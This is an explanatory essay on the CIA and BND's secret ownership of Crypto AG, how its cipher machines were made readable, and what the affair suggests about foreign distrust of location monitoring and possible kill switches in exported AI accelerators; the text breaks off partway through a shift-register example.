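# The Crypto AG Affair and Foreign Distrust of Monitoring in Exported AI Chips

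## What does a government take on trust when it buys foreign security hardware?

Crypto AG was a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines, which governments use to scramble messages that others might intercept. In June 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), secretly bought the company in equal shares, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two specialists in old cipher equipment. Its customers included Argentina, Egypt, India, Iran, Italy, Libya and Saudi Arabia. Many of them received machines whose encryption the two agencies could break, and the agencies read those customers' messages. The CIA was sole owner from 1994 until 2018, when successor companies took over the business. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF made the story public in February 2020.

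Counts of Crypto AG's customers differ widely. Nehring (2020), in *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*, counts more than 120 countries and adds that the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. The University of Warwick counts over sixty. The customers included friendly governments. The South American states of Operation Condor, a joint campaign of repression by military regimes, used the machines without realising that the CIA owned the manufacturer, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020).

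The central facts are not in serious doubt. The Swiss parliament's oversight committee for the intelligence services (GPDel) obtained a copy of the American agencies' internal history of the operation and published its findings in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). It judged the history genuine, although it found many mistakes in the passages about Switzerland.

Anyone outside the United States who wants to build advanced AI now has to make a similar purchase. They need accelerators, which are chips designed to train and run AI models, and most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs). A few firms supply the best ones, and some of these chips now run alongside software that reports their location. Foreign buyers, especially those in rival countries, have to decide how far to trust what the vendor says about the equipment.

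### How a guarded key can still fail

Every cipher machine combines an algorithm with a key. The algorithm is the fixed method of scrambling, which the maker builds in. The key is a secret setting that the user can change and that the sender and receiver must share. In one very old cipher, the algorithm moves each letter some number of places along the alphabet, and the key is that number. With the key 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. Keeping the key secret does not protect the message, because the algorithm allows only 25 keys that change anything, and an eavesdropper can try them all in minutes.

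A modern machine offers far more keys, but they protect the buyer only if the maker is honest. Suppose the maker advertises a key of 128 binary digits. That gives 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a computer trying a billion every second would need some 10^22 years to try them all. But suppose the designer has arranged the algorithm so that anyone who knows the trick can work out all but 40 of those digits from the scrambled text. The same computer could then try the remaining 2^40 combinations, about 1.1 trillion, in 18 minutes.

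The figures are invented, but the outcome is what the Swiss investigators meant by a "weak" device, one whose encryption somebody could break with a realistic effort. The agencies called such a machine "readable".

The owner of a machine with a bad algorithm has little chance of noticing. The machine scrambles and unscrambles correctly, the output looks like noise, and the key never leaves the safe. Poor keys can also make a good machine insecure. For this reason, William Friedman, the US Army cryptographer who later became chief cryptologist of the National Security Agency, disliked the 1930s machines of Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who later founded Crypto AG. They were safe in theory, Crypto Museum explains, but a user could set them up in ways that made them easy to break. Better training can prevent that sort of mistake, but it can't fix a bad algorithm, because users don't control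 the algorithm.

A *backdoor* is a deliberate weakness, a hidden flaw or access path that the maker knows about and the buyer does not. According to Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG*, the press accused the company of installing backdoors for years before the proof came out, and the company dismissed the stories as "pure invention". Such accusations are hard to settle because they depend on what the maker knew, and an outsider who takes the machine apart may be unable to tell a deliberate flaw from an honest mistake in the mathematics.

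### What the customers could not see

Crypto AG's customers trusted the firm's home state as well as its algorithm. A vendor is bound by the law of its home state, which for Crypto AG was Switzerland, a country that belonged to no military alliance. Crypto Museum notes that the firm could therefore sell almost anywhere with virtually no restrictions. The GPDel inferred that Swiss companies make attractive cover for foreign intelligence services because other states see little reason to feel threatened by Switzerland.

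Switzerland, the company's home state, was also more involved than it seemed. The Swiss foreign intelligence service knew from the autumn of 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it was exporting weak devices. The service began collecting the technical details it needed to break the ciphers itself, and later secured lasting access to those details with American consent. Over the next 25 years, nearly all the ministers responsible for the service heard nothing about the operation.

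Buyers also assumed that one customer's machine was as good as another's. The GPDel concluded that Crypto AG had never supplied weak equipment to the Swiss authorities, though it was supplying it to others. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a partial English translation of the committee's findings with commentary, cites a 2007 fact sheet that described many manufacturers building weaknesses into devices for some of their customers, with the intelligence agencies of the United States and certain allies behind the practice. A favourable verdict from one buyer's experts was therefore of little use to another buyer, unless that buyer could establish that it had received the same product.

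According to the GPDel, the Swiss government avoided the fate of the foreign customers because its officials could examine the machines they bought and even influence the design, since the supplier developed and built them in Switzerland. The officials also needed cryptologists of their own. The committee regarded the skill of checking a cipher machine as inseparable from the skill of breaking other people's ciphers, which few governments have in any depth. It wrote that the Swiss state has practically no influence over a foreign supplier's trustworthiness and should therefore get its encryption from domestic industry.

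Most countries could not follow this rule, and it would not have been enough even for Switzerland. The same inquiry found that a different Swiss company, which the broadcaster SRF later identified as Omnisec, had sold insecure devices to the federal administration, including the intelligence services. The ability to inspect equipment and recognise faults seems to have protected the Swiss more than the supplier's nationality did. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* mentions that they found weaknesses in several types of device and repaired them.

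### Reading, reporting and disabling

People use the word "backdoor" for at least three things that a buyer of foreign hardware may fear. Each does a different kind of damage, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Crypto AG's history directly supports the fear that someone else can read the buyer's secrets. In 1986 a bomb killed three people at the La Belle discotheque in West Berlin, and President Ronald Reagan declared that the United States had irrefutable proof of Libyan responsibility. Nehring writes that this proof came from intercepted communications from the Libyan embassy in East Berlin. A weak cipher machine does not have to send anything extra, because an eavesdropper can collect the buyer's ordinary messages in transit without leaving a trace on the buyer's premises. Interception is a separate job and can be a large one. To make use of what it knew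 about the weak algorithms, the Swiss service relied on an army unit that monitored radio traffic, and later on a satellite interception system called Onyx.

A second worry is that the device reports on its owner. Telemetry consists of measurements that a device takes of its own state or use and sends to someone else. Data centres have ordinary reasons to want it, such as spotting an overheating server before it fails. Nvidia, the leading American designer of accelerators, offers a monitoring system called Fleet Intelligence that collects each GPU's physical location along with figures on temperature, power draw, memory traffic and utilisation. According to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the customer installs and manages a program that gathers the data and sends it to Nvidia's cloud platform.

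Telemetry becomes governance telemetry when someone uses it to check that a chip complies with a law, a licence or an international agreement, even if the measurements stay the same. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence mainly as a tool for running data centres. It now plans to make the system compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States, so that it can verify the identity and location of chips during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes the requirement. A customer who was willing to let a vendor monitor a processor's temperature might object to helping a foreign government check where the processor is.

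Unlike Crypto AG, Nvidia has announced the channel. It describes the software as open source and fully auditable, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program only reads data from the machines. The buyer's doubt is therefore narrower, about whether other channels exist and whether the data will be used only for the announced purpose. Reporting also requires some transmission, which a watchful owner can look for, whereas a weak algorithm gives no such clue.

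Finally, buyers fear a *kill switch*, a mechanism that lets someone other than the owner disable the device remotely. Unlike a cipher machine with a secret weakness, which still works for its buyer, a disabled accelerator is useless. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses one design that would allow this, called offline licensing. The chip would perform operations only if it held a valid cryptographic licence. If each licence covered a fixed amount of computation, the licensing authority could stop a data centre by declining to issue new ones.

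Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence only monitors GPUs and cannot switch them off or alter their behaviour, which Jacobs treats as a choice meant to calm fears about kill switches. If Nvidia's claim is correct, the system raises the second fear and not the third. That limit may not last, however. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could reveal which chips had ended up in export-controlled countries and allow somebody to deactivate them there. They see this as an advantage, because it might let companies keep selling to third countries that would otherwise face export controls. But it also gives the controlled countries a reason to distrust location reports from the start.

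### Why accelerators raise the question now

Computing power is one of the few ingredients of AI that a government can count and withhold, because it depends on physical chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. O'Gara and colleagues point out that very few companies supply these AI accelerators, mostly in countries allied with the United States, with Nvidia prominent in design and the Taiwanese firm TSMC in manufacturing. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, yet frontier developers typically train their systems on a great many of them, sometimes more than 100,000. The United States forbids Chinese companies to buy the advanced models without a licence, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the authorities believe that billions of dollars' worth have reached Chinese buyers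 through intermediaries. This suspicion drives much of the interest in tracking. Nvidia announced the requirement for foreign neoclouds on 30 November, the day before its chief executive was due to appear before committees of Congress, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. International agreements would make the data that chips report even more important. If states promised to limit certain kinds of AI development, each would want evidence that the others were complying. O'Gara and colleagues propose that hardware could supply this evidence, for example by recording how much computation a training run had used.

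The parties to such an agreement would have conflicting interests in the chip. The state that relies on the chip's reports needs them to be true even when the owner wants to falsify them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want protection against physical tampering by attackers as capable as a government, which they list as an unsolved problem. The owner needs assurance that the chip discloses only what the agreement requires. But a sealed component that stops the owner from altering the reports may also prevent the kind of inspection that protected the Swiss, leaving the owner unable to find out what else the component does.

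O'Gara and colleagues take the owner's concerns seriously. They warn that careless designs could leak trade secrets or increase government surveillance, and they treat privacy as a condition of the scheme. But they also assume that access to large-scale AI computing should depend on rules "agreed by democratic nations". China is probably the most important country for any such agreement to include, and it has no obvious reason to accept that premise.

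Crypto AG's customers needed to know who really owned the vendor and what its home state was willing to tolerate. They also needed a way to tell whether their machines were as strong as those sold to the Swiss. Before relying on a monitored AI chip, a state needs to know all of this, and also what information leaves the chip, who receives it, and whether anyone outside the building can shut the chip down.

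## How did two intelligence services come to control Crypto AG?

American intelligence had influenced what Crypto AG sold, and to whom, for almost twenty years before the CIA and the BND bought the company in 1970. That influence began with a friendship between the founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American codebreaker William Friedman.

### Hagelin, Friedman and the M-209

Hagelin and Friedman both came from the Russian Empire. Hagelin's father managed the Nobel family's oil fields in Baku, and Friedman's family fled the pogroms for the United States when he was a baby. According to Crypto Museum, they met in 1937, while Hagelin was touring the United States with a portable cipher machine, and stayed in touch for the next thirty years.

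In May 1940, a month after Germany invaded Norway, Hagelin sailed from Italy to New York with two dismantled cipher machines in his luggage. The US Army adopted an improved version, the M-209, and a typewriter company in Syracuse built about 140,000 of them. *The Gentleman's Agreement* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) puts the price of the patent rights at just over $3 million, of which about $2.5 million went to Hagelin personally. The M-209 was not especially secure, and German codebreakers could read a message in under four hours if they had intercepted two with the same key. The army accepted this because it used the machine for tactical messages, which were usually out of date by then.

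The end of World War II nearly ruined Hagelin's business. In 1947 he sold only 54 machines, while American dealers were offering surplus M-209s for as little as $2 each. He complained to Friedman, who could do little about it. The surplus later gave the American agencies leverage over Hagelin, because they could release more of it if he refused to cooperate.

They badly wanted Hagelin to cooperate. In the late 1940s the United States and Britain could read most countries' high-level encrypted messages, and many of those countries used his older machines. His new CX machines threatened to end this, because their cipher wheels advanced by irregular steps. In February 1951 a prototype reached the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), the predecessor of the National Security Agency (NSA), and AFSA's existing methods failed against it.

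### An agreement nobody would sign

Friedman proposed that Hagelin keep selling machines whose messages American intelligence could read to everyone, and let the CIA control all sales of the CX machines. Hagelin would also report on his customers, and American intelligence might use his foreign offices to gather information. In return, he would receive $700,000, help moving his family to the United States, and $600 a month as a consultant. About $250,000 of the lump sum would go to Stuart Hedden, Hagelin's American representative, who had negotiated it. Hedden became the CIA's inspector general in 1952.

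The committee that oversaw AFSA turned the plan down because its members did not trust Hagelin. Friedman tried again in June 1951, warning that the United States would be blind within a few years, and they refused again. Three months later AFSA had the US patent office place Hagelin's new design under a secrecy order. As Friedman pointed out, the order made little sense because Hagelin had already filed the patent in ten other countries. AFSA withdrew it the following March.

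Hagelin behaved as though the committee had said yes. He passed on details of his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to evaluate, which Crypto Museum doubts he would have done even for his best customer. In December 1953 he met Friedman and the NSA's director, Ralph Canine, in the United States and agreed not to sell secure machines to countries on an NSA list. He also promised the United States first refusal if he ever sold the company. Two days later the United States Communications Intelligence Board, which supervised the codebreaking agencies, rejected this deal too. Some members thought the NSA should not encourage sales to NATO countries. Others objected to showing a foreign businessman the list, because he could learn from it which countries' messages the NSA was trying to read.

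The two sides continued under a temporary "gentleman's understanding" while the NSA worked out an offer the board would accept. In February 1955, Friedman spent a week at Hagelin's home in Zug. In *Report of Visit to Crypto A.G. (Hagelin)*, Friedman (1955) wrote that he went to learn about the firm's new machines and make a proposal. Under the proposal, according to Reuvers and Simons, Hagelin would give up sales to the listed countries without compensation, and the NSA would approve the CX-52 for NATO and write its manuals. Hagelin accepted immediately and said he wanted nothing in writing.

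During the same visit, Hagelin went through his order book country by country. When Friedman suggested treating Yugoslavia as a Soviet satellite rather than like the Arab countries, Hagelin said that was fine.

Sources date the gentleman's agreement differently. The Washington Post's investigation, which also appeared in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, says it was sealed with a handshake at a Washington club in 1951. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, who study intelligence history at the University of Warwick, give 1953. Crypto Museum dates Friedman's first offer to January 1950, but Reuvers and Simons, who run the museum, had earlier described him presenting his terms to AFSA and the CIA in May 1951. The confusion is understandable because Hagelin was keeping to an agreement that the American side had repeatedly refused to approve.

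The Americans kept their side of the deal badly, even after 1955. Friedman had a heart attack in April 1955, and the deal soon fell apart without him. The NSA refused to write the promised manual for NATO, and its codebreakers again resisted giving Hagelin the list of countries. Late in the year the agency sent someone to apologise, and Hagelin accepted. He liked the United States and was grateful for favours to his relatives, one of whom had got a job with the NSA or the army. He must also have remembered the surplus M-209s.

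But Hagelin grew impatient as unsold CX machines filled the warehouse and Siemens, the German electronics company, sold in countries that were closed to him. According to the National Security Archive, he complained about this competition in later letters. He began secretly selling CX machines to those countries, and by late 1957 buyers in Asia and the Middle East had taken 347 of them. Reuvers and Simons date the start of these sales to early 1956, but the museum's later history puts the decision in 1957.

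### From a licence to a takeover

Hagelin was now 65 and thinking of retirement. He did not think his son Bo was capable of running the company, and he was not keen to sell to Siemens either. The NSA called Friedman out of retirement to visit Hagelin in September 1957, and Friedman reminded him that he could sell to the Americans.

The NSA disliked the idea, and in May 1958 it handed its Hagelin files to the CIA. The CIA's negotiator, an American lawyer in Paris named John Ferguson, arranged to pay $2 million for the company, followed by at least five annual payments of $50,000. The money would pass through a Swiss front company while a German businessman, Eric Warburg, posed as the owner. In 1959 accountants concluded that the firm was worth less than $2 million, and in October the NSA withdrew its consent.

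The CIA settled for a licence, which Hagelin signed on 10 November 1960. He kept the company and could sell anything to NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland, while a chart attached to the contract fixed what other countries could buy. Crypto Museum reports compensation of $600,000 and a yearly fee of $75,000. The Daily Herald gives $855,000 and $70,000 a year, plus cash for marketing. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, put the payment at nearly a million dollars a year, which is so far above the other figures that it may be a mistake.

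Under the licence, Hagelin also took back secure machines. Brazil had bought a model that used random key tape, which is unbreakable if used properly, and he persuaded the Brazilians to swap it for one whose messages could be read. By 1969, Argentina was the only country still using an unbreakable machine. The company was growing fast and sold 5,089 machines in 1963.

CIA officers called this a denial operation because it kept good equipment away from certain countries. The operation changed in the mid-1960s, when Hagelin's engineers had to move from gears to electronics and had little idea how to do it. The NSA designed the scrambling method for their first electronic machine and made sure it could break the encryption. The agencies no longer had to steer customers towards old machines, because they could also read messages encrypted on the newest ones.

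### The purchase of June 1970

In January 1967 a French official approached Hagelin with an offer to buy Crypto AG on behalf of the French and German governments. Later that month Hagelin reported the offer to his CIA case officer. Wilhelm Göing, the deputy head of West Germany's cipher authority, the ZfCh, had already made the same offer to Sture Nyberg, who ran the company from day to day. The Americans took more than two years to respond. Dobson and colleagues attribute the delay to the NSA's belief that buying the firm would add little, because customers were already weakening their own communications through careless use.

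Early in 1969 Göing flew to Washington to ask whether the Americans wanted to join. The NSA declined in March but changed its mind in September, when it heard that the Germans still meant to go ahead. The Americans insisted on leaving the French out. Siemens was to put up the German half of the money and pose as sole owner, but it backed out in December. The BND did not have enough in its budget, so the chancellor's intelligence coordinator raised the money.

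Hagelin sold Crypto AG on 4 June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs, payable in three instalments, with each agency paying half. Crypto Museum converts this to about $7 million, while the Daily Herald and Kornbluh's *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (2020) both give $5.75 million. The lower figure is probably a better conversion, since the dollar was then worth a little under 4.4 francs.

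Hagelin had already made the company's ownership very hard to trace. Around 1950, to reduce his taxes, he had put Crypto AG under a Liechtenstein holding company called AEH. Officially, AEH belonged to Anstalt Domar, which the Liechtenstein law firm Marxer and Goop had created. The real owner was a foundation of Hagelin's, which held the bearer shares. Bearer shares belong to whoever holds them, and no register has to name the owner.

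The buyers kept this structure and changed who held the shares. The BND sent the money to a Munich trust company, the Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft (DTG), through the Bundesvermögensverwaltung (BVV), a federal property office that the BND often used for covert payments. DTG then paid Hagelin's foundation for its rights in AEH. Anstalt Domar stayed on as the apparent owner and issued DTG a transfer document with the new owner's name left blank. DTG passed the document to the BND through the BVV. On 12 June, the BND transferred half the shares to the CIA in a memorandum that DTG never saw.

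Nobody along the chain needed to know more than the next link. The agencies also had a false answer ready for people outside it who might ask too many questions. Crypto Museum describes these layers:

| Who | Owner in the cover story |
|---|---|
| Marxer and Goop | DTG |
| DTG | The BVV |
| French and Swedish intelligence | Siemens |
| Motorola's chief executive | Siemens, with the CIA and NSA supplying designs |

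Some of these people probably guessed more. According to the BND's own history, the law firm received a yearly salary "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance". Swedish intelligence had contacts inside the company who probably kept it fully informed.

Nyberg was the only board member who knew about the CIA. His successor as chief executive, Heinz Wagner, came from Siemens and received technical training at the NSA before he took over in January 1976. The mathematician Kjell-Ove Widman learned the truth at a recruitment meeting in Munich in 1979 and then worked for the agencies among the company's engineers. In NPR's *Uncovering The CIA's Audacious Operation That Gave Them Access To State Secrets*, Greg Miller, the Post reporter who obtained the CIA history, says that only the chief executive and one or two board members knew at any given time. However, Peter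 Frutiger, the head of research until 1977, told a Swiss newspaper in 2020 that he had knowingly cooperated with the CIA and NSA, although the agencies thought he had worked out the secret for himself.

The CIA and BND set policy together at regular secret meetings. NSA mathematicians designed algorithms that let the agencies read the encrypted messages, and these reached the company through a cover firm called Intercom Associates. The ZfCh worked through Siemens, which provided an advisory board and several managers in exchange for 5 percent of sales. Motorola joined in the mid-1970s to build the electronics for a new generation of machines. Miller says Siemens and Motorola both knew they were working with intelligence services, though perhaps not every detail. The BND kept the accounts and handed the CIA its share of the profits in cash in an underground car park.

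### Why the Germans left

The partners disagreed about whom to spy on. Crypto Museum says they at first allowed every NATO country, along with Sweden and Switzerland, to buy secure machines, but the NSA kept removing allies from the list, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. Dover and Aldrich describe a narrower promise from the start, the "Four Pillars Agreement", which protected only the United States, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and their banks. The BND disliked selling its allies machines whose messages could be read. It was also angry to learn in the 1970s that the Americans had been telling Britain about the operation, and it vetoed a British attempt to join.

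By the early 1990s the BND had other reasons to leave the partnership. Crypto AG was no longer profitable and would soon need money from its owners. A reunified Germany also had more to lose if its European partners learned of the operation, and discovery seemed more likely after Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen in 1992.

The German exit happened in stages, so accounts date it to either 1993 or 1994. According to the CIA history, the two agencies agreed on a price of $17 million on 9 September 1993. They signed a memorandum in December, and the CIA paid $12 million in advance. The BND handed over its shares on 30 June 1994, which left the CIA as sole owner.

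The CIA claimed it went on sharing the intelligence with the Germans afterwards, but a BND officer recalled that the Americans altered some algorithms so that the Germans could no longer break them. Crypto Museum reports that Widman had doubts about ending joint ownership because he had seen it as a way for the two agencies to keep each other honest. He retired in January 1995.

The CIA kept the firm going for more than twenty years after that, at times with American government money. In 2018 the owners split the business and sold it to two new companies, for what officials estimated was a combined $50 million to $70 million. The old Crypto AG went into liquidation and ceased to exist on 31 October 2019. The 1998 end date for CIA ownership in the transcript of Miller's NPR interview looks like a slip, since he also says the agency carried on for decades after the Germans left.

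### How much the agencies could read

The percentages quoted about the operation measure different things. The most frequently quoted is that Crypto AG at times, including in the 1980s, accounted for roughly 40 percent of all the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. Another covers only the NSA's G group, which was responsible for the world outside the Soviet bloc and Asia. By the early 1980s, Crypto machines supplied more than half of that group's intelligence.

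According to Crypto Museum, the NSA was reading about 57 percent of the enciphered messages it intercepted in 1977, and it estimated that without the operation it would have read 29 percent at most. The museum also reports that by 1980 the NSA could read 96 percent of the traffic it intercepted from electronic machines the agencies had influenced, compared with about 7 percent for new machines from Gretag, an independent Swiss rival.

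The intelligence could be valuable. During the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, President Jimmy Carter regularly asked the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, how Tehran was reacting to the latest messages. Inman says his agency could answer about 85 percent of the time. The Daily Herald reports that Americans intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages during the Iran–Iraq War, but Crypto Museum says the NSA decrypted 19,000 in 1988 alone. Both say that 80 to 90 percent of Iran's traffic was readable.

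For a while this spying also paid for itself. Annual sales rose from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, and by about 1980 the company had $20 million in cash. The two agencies spent the profits on other operations, but by 1987 the company was no longer making any. At its height it held 80 to 90 percent of the world market, partly because the agencies spread rumours about its competitor Gretag and gained influence over many other manufacturers, so a customer who left Crypto AG could easily end up with another supplier that Western intelligence controlled.

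The number of customers depends on what one counts. Dover and Aldrich and the Daily Herald both say that more than 120 countries bought from the company, which seems to be the total over its whole history. Kornbluh writes of more than 100. The Warwick researchers give a figure of over sixty without explaining it, but Crypto Museum lists 62 countries, plus the United Nations, that the leaked documents identify as targets. The lower figure may well come from that list, which the museum thinks is incomplete. Some customers, including Sweden and Switzerland, bought secure machines and so were not victims.

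### How far to trust the leaked histories

Most of what is known about the years after 1970 comes from two documents that the intelligence services wrote themselves. The CIA finished a 96-page history in 2004, called *Minerva* after its code name for the company, and BND officials compiled an oral history in 2008. Journalists from The Washington Post, ZDF and SRF had access to both, but their source allowed them to publish only excerpts.

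According to Dover and Aldrich, the CIA text was a summary of a secret three-volume study, prepared as a memento for the Germans, and CIA staff gave it a low classification so they could hand it over. BND veterans then wrote their own version because they thought the American one contained errors. Both texts celebrate the operation and say little about what the agencies knew of murders and repression by governments whose messages they were reading. The CIA text also contains simple mistakes. For example, it gives 1979 as the year the NSA mathematician Peter Jenks died, but according to Crypto Museum he had left the agency and lived for another ten years.

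Dover and Aldrich find it reassuring that the two services agree on the essentials even though they were arguing with each other. Their agreement is reasonable evidence for the purchase itself, which neither had any obvious reason to invent. It is weaker evidence for claims about how well the operation worked, because both services wanted to look successful.

Documents that the NSA released in 2014 provide separate evidence for the years before 1970. The release contains more than 7,600 documents about Friedman's career, over 400 of which concern Hagelin or his company. They confirm the negotiations, the visits to Zug and American alarm about the CX machines. A draft NSA history of the firm also mentions an informal contact, "probably Friedman". But the agency blacked out much of the material. Reuvers and Simons filled some of the gaps by comparing three copies of the 1955 report that the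 NSA had censored differently. They filled others only in 2020, using the leaked histories, so their list of the 1955 terms is not entirely independent of those histories.

Dover and Aldrich think Friedman wanted people to find out, and he did not hide his plans for his papers. According to an NSA memo, he told Hagelin in August 1966 that he would give them to a new research foundation, and Hagelin thought this was the correct decision. But the papers cannot confirm the purchase, because Friedman died the year before it.

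The best outside evidence of foreign ownership comes from the Swiss parliamentary inquiry, which found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about the foreign owners since 1993. Minutes of an August 1975 meeting at Motorola, which the Baltimore Sun obtained twenty years later, support the account of how the agencies influenced the designs. The minutes list an NSA employee and a CIA employee among the participants, both as representatives of Intercom Associates.

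The academic studies offer limited independent confirmation. Aldrich worked with the journalists on their investigation, and his article with Dover relies heavily on the documents they obtained, as well as on interviews. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring also use the CIA and BND papers. Inman and other former officials have confirmed the general story. The percentages are much harder to check because, as Kornbluh points out, the intercepted messages and the reports based on them are still secret.

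## How were the machines made readable without the buyers noticing?

Codebreakers could read messages from the older Hagelin machines because they understood the machines well and customers often set them up badly. From the mid-1960s the agencies wrote the algorithms themselves, which was more reliable. The mechanical machines are easier to explain because every part of the algorithm is a piece of metal.

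### How an M-209 scrambles a letter

The M-209, which the US Army used in World War II, has six wheels side by side, with 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 positions. Each position has a small pin that the user sets to active or inactive. A drum of 27 sliding bars sits behind the wheels. Each bar has two movable lugs, and the user places each lug opposite one of the wheels or in a neutral position.

To encipher a letter, the operator selects it on a dial and turns a knob. Each wheel presents one pin to the drum. If the pin is active, an arm catches every lug opposite that wheel and pushes the lug's bar sideways. The number of bars that slide, from 0 to 27, is the shift for that letter. The machine reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z and B becomes Y, and then moves the result along by the shift. If five bars slide, A becomes Z and then E, five places further on. The recipient's machine, with the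 same settings, turns E back into A by the same procedure.

All six wheels then advance by one position and present new pins, so the next letter usually gets a different shift. Because no two wheel sizes share a common factor, the wheels return to their starting arrangement only after 26 × 25 × 23 × 21 × 19 × 17 = 101,405,850 letters. This number is the machine's *period*, after which the stream of shifts repeats.

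The number of possible keys is enormous too. Klausis Krypto Kolumne, a cryptography blog, divides the key into three parts: the pins, the lugs and the starting positions of the wheels. The wheels have 131 pins in total, so the pins alone can be set in 2^131 ways, more than the 2^128 keys of a good modern cipher.

Neither number makes the machine secure, because the long stream of shifts is a combination of six short ones. The smallest wheel uses the same pin for the 1st letter, the 18th and every 17th letter after that. A codebreaker can write the message in 17 columns and look for differences between them, since an active pin tends to produce larger shifts. The other wheels repeat at their own intervals, so the codebreaker can work out the pins one wheel at a time without trying all 2^131 arrangements.

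Using the same key twice is even worse. Two messages with identical settings have identical shifts, so subtracting one message from the other cancels the shifts and leaves a result that depends only on the two original texts. If the codebreaker correctly guesses a word in one message, the corresponding part of the other appears. This is why the Germans did so much better with pairs of messages on the same key. Even so, Crypto Museum's *M-209* reports that they read only about 10 percent of the American traffic from these machines, including 4 percent for which they needed captured keys. Decryption usually took seven to ten days.

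American codebreakers later built a machine for the job, WARLOCK I, which went into service in 1951. In the 1970s the computer scientists Dennis Ritchie, Jim Reeds and Bob Morris found a way to solve M-209 messages of 2,000 to 2,500 letters without knowing any of the original text. After talking to the NSA, they decided not to publish, because some countries still used machines that worked on the same principle. But a single short message with good settings is still hard to break. According to Crypto Museum, the researcher Jean-François Bouchaudy found in 2012 that even supercomputers could not break such a message if it had fewer than 400 letters.

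### Bad advice in the manual

The machine's security therefore depended heavily on how the user set it. If the user leaves every pin inactive on the 26- and 25-pin wheels, those wheels contribute nothing and the period falls to 156,009 letters. Alternating active and inactive pins on the largest wheel makes its pattern repeat every two letters instead of every 26. Putting all the lugs opposite one wheel leaves only two possible shifts. The machine still enciphers and deciphers correctly with any of these settings.

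A manual can do this sort of damage without anyone altering the machine, by recommending tidy patterns or leaving out warnings. These examples are illustrative and don't come from a known doctored manual, but the practice is part of the leaked history. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA and CIA agreed in 1963 to rewrite the instructions so that customers would get different ideas of how to use the machines securely.

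Two manuals for the CX-52 provide some physical evidence as well. Crypto Museum's *Hagelin CX-52* reports that they have the same document number, but the one that came with a machine France's military police received in 1963 gives somewhat better advice on proper use. France belonged to NATO, whose members could buy secure equipment at the time, so the difference fits the policy. That copy has no date, however, so the difference could also be an ordinary revision.

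### What irregular stepping changed

Codebreakers could no longer use their neat columns against the CX-52, because in its standard form each wheel could advance by anything from zero to five positions after a letter. Teeth on the sliding bars drove the wheels, some only if their bar had slid and others only if it had not. The pins and lugs determined which bars slid, so the secret settings now controlled the movement of the wheels as well as the shifts. To work out the pin settings, a codebreaker needed to know the wheels' positions, which depended on those same settings.

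Irregular movement had a drawback for users, though, because it made the period of a CX-52 hard to predict from its settings. The period of an M-209 with well-chosen pins can be calculated by multiplication. The Norwegian armed forces' cipher board studied the CX-52 design for six weeks in 1952 and reported to NATO that a user could very easily choose settings with a short period. The board knew of no way to find settings that guaranteed a long one. Crypto Museum thinks the Norwegians probably had an early prototype and that Hagelin fixed some of the problems, but short periods remained possible in the machine he sold.

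The stepping still made the CX-52 harder to read. By 1980 the NSA was reading about 50 percent of CX-52 traffic, compared with 82 percent of traffic from older mechanical Hagelin machines, according to CIA figures that Crypto Museum reproduces.

Hagelin could also make a CX-52 weaker by fitting different parts. In the 1950s he tracked the variants with secret suffixes that he left off the machine's label. The CX-52a had the irregular movement. In the CX-52b all the wheels advanced by the same fixed number of positions. The CX-52c, the weakest, imitated the older machines and had wheels of 25, 26, 34, 38, 42 and 46. Because five of these numbers are even, wheels that advance one position at a time return to their starting arrangement after 101,405,850 letters, exactly as in the M-209, although the wheel sizes look like an improvement.

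In 1965 the NSA mathematician Peter Jenks modified the CX-52 so that it always had a long period. Crypto AG sold the modified machine, the CX-52M, as a more secure model, and customers ordered it in quantity. But Jenks had also made the movement of the wheels predictable to the NSA, and Hagelin knew this and kept quiet. Crypto Museum considers the new version weaker than the old one. Customers might have known that the old model's period could be short, but they were unlikely to find the new flaw.

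### Shift registers

Jenks used the same idea in the company's first electronic machine, the H-460, which had shift registers instead of wheels. The Daily Herald dates the machine to 1967, while Crypto Museum's *H-460* puts the first deliveries in 1970.

A shift register is a row of electronic cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step the digits move one place to the left, and the leftmost digit becomes the output. The circuit fills the empty cell on the right with the sum of the digits from certain cells, where 1 + 1 = 0. The sender adds the output to the message, digit by digit, under the same rule. The recipient produces the same output and adds it again, which cancels it and leaves the message.

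Even a four-cell register shows both the appeal and the danger. Suppose the key is 1000 and each new digit is the sum of the two leftmost cells.

| Step | Register | Output | New digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 0001 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 3 | 0010 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
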